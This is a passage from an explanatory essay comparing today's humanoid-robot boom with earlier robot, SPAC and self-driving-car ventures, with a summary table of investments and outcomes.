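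Symbotic, which automates whole warehouses, also listed through a SPAC in 2022. Its shares traded at more than $50 in late 2025, five times the usual SPAC price. Walmart was by far its largest customer and had ordered systems for all 42 of its regional distribution centres in the United States. Robot makers that listed through SPACs did not all fail, but SPACs let companies go public long before they had orders like Walmart's.

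### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are another attempt to use learned software in places full of people, and companies have spent far more on them than on humanoids. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021. It committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later put in $2.6 billion in cash and assets. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its stake.

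GM bought another start-up, Cruise, in 2016. Investors valued it at more than $30 billion in 2021, and it began carrying paying passengers in San Francisco the next year. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and that month investors valued it at $126 billion. At $20 a ride, those rides would bring in about $416 million a year, so the valuation would be about 300 times revenue. The technology works well enough for the public to use every day, but investors still need many years of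 rapid growth to justify that price.

Waymo shows that people can dismiss a technology too early. Many commentators gave up on self-driving cars when Argo closed, less than four years before Waymo reached that scale. But Waymo needed 17 years and a parent company, Alphabet, with enormous advertising profits. Most humanoid makers have no such parent and need new investors every year or two.

A humanoid in a factory has an easier start than a self-driving car in that it can usually stop when it is unsure, while a car that stops in traffic may cause an accident. But driving is a single job with fairly uniform controls, and a robot meant for general factory work has to learn many jobs.

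### What separated the survivors

Several survivors started with a narrow task. Kiva moved shelves, Unimation's robots welded car bodies, and Waymo opened in part of one metropolitan area. But Universal's arm does many jobs, and Berkshire Grey's focus on warehouses did not save it. A narrow task helps engineers make the robot reliable sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that customers will pay more than the robot costs to make and support.

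Buyers who measured their savings also gave some makers a solid start. Amazon, for example, knew what Kiva's robots did for its own subsidiaries. Unimation was an exception, since its early customers could not show a payback by their usual methods, yet robotic welding spread throughout the car industry. Ordinary accounts can miss benefits such as better quality. Measurement also helps only when managers act on it, and GM carried on despite having disappointing figures by 1985.

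Low integration cost alone does not seem to explain Universal's success, because Rethink promised the same thing. A worker could teach Rethink's Baxter quickly, but that was little use if it could not then do the job accurately. Conventional robots, by contrast, have sold in the millions despite high integration costs. *Programmable Automation Industries* put the robot at over half the cost of an installation in the early 1980s. By 2018 its share was about a third, according to International Federation of Robotics estimates. Robots became cheaper much faster than the work of integrating them did, so a humanoid that really avoided this work would have a larger advantage now than in 1984.

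GM's cancelled orders ruined some robot makers that depended on it, but GMF cut its prices, found other customers and had record sales of $223 million in 1990. Symbotic depends heavily on Walmart and has prospered because Walmart has kept buying. Investors can't easily know whether a company's largest customer will keep buying, and Agility's $300 million order carries the same uncertainty.

Companies with rich owners also had mixed results. Waymo survived because Alphabet kept funding it, but Westinghouse did not save Unimation, and GM gave up on Cruise. A large company can pay for years of losses but can also close a project when its priorities change.

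### How far the comparison goes

A list of famous booms will make failure look more common than it was, because people remember spectacular failures better than steady businesses. They are more likely to retell the story of robots that spray-painted each other than that of Japanese robot arms that welded car bodies for ten years without trouble. In the late 1990s, WardsAuto published a columnist's apology for predicting the end of the assembly line in 1985, but journalists rarely write about technologies they correctly ignored.

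The cases are also few, and the same companies appear in several of them. GM was the main customer in the 1980s robot boom and later owned Cruise. SoftBank made Pepper, bought Berkshire Grey and sponsored the SPAC that merged with Symbotic. Any apparent lesson about robots may therefore partly reflect the habits of these two large companies.

Learned control is the best reason to expect a different result this time. Most 1980s robots repeated fixed movements, while the newest humanoids can fold towels in homes they have never seen. Enthusiasts in the 1980s also expected better software and sensors to create a much larger market. In early 1983, American factories had only 400 to 500 vision systems, and one forecast was for up to 50,000 within ten years. Today's robots are much more capable, but they still have to be fast and reliable enough to justify their cost.

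China's position resembles Japan's in the 1980s, with a large home market, government support and cheap machines. Chinese companies ship about 95% of the world's humanoids, by IDC's count. American makers could again lose most of the market even if demand grows as they hope. Import restrictions may protect them at home, which would help their shareholders but make factories pay more for robots.

The table compares the main cases on the same points.

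| Case | Promise | Money invested | Main buyers | What the machines did | What investors got | What happened to the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US robot makers, 1980s | A market of $1 billion or more by 1990 | $107 million for Unimation alone | Carmakers, above all GM | Welded and painted well, but often cost too much to support | Early sellers did well, most makers lost money | Spread under mainly Japanese and European makers |
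| GM's automation, 1980s | Lower costs than Japanese rivals | About $45 billion, only a small part for robots | GM itself | Caused long stoppages at first | A 35% gain from 1981 to 1987, far behind Ford | GM kept what worked and removed the rest |
| Kiva | Less walking in warehouses | Tens of millions of dollars | Online shops and retailers | Carried shelves to workers | $775 million from Amazon | Over a million robots at Amazon |
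| Universal Robots and Rethink | Easy automation for small firms | About $150 million at Rethink | Manufacturers | Universal's arm was accurate, Baxter less so | At least $285 million at Universal, heavy losses at Rethink | Collaborative arms became a modest, lasting market |
| Jibo and Pepper | Companions and helpers | About $70 million at Jibo | Households, shops and banks | Talked and entertained | Jibo failed, SoftBank stopped making Pepper | Smart speakers took over the home uses |
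| Robot makers listed through SPACs | Fast growth after listing | Valuations of $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion at Sarcos and Berkshire Grey | Retailers, logistics firms, the military | Sorted goods, lifted loads | $1.40 a share at Berkshire Grey, large losses at Sarcos, large gains at Symbotic | Warehouse systems survived, Sarcos turned to software |
| Self-driving cars | Robotaxis by about 2020 | Over $10 billion at Cruise, $3.6 billion committed to Argo | The companies' own taxi services | Drove passengers in selected cities | Large losses at Argo and Cruise, a $126 billion valuation for Waymo | In daily use, years later than promised |
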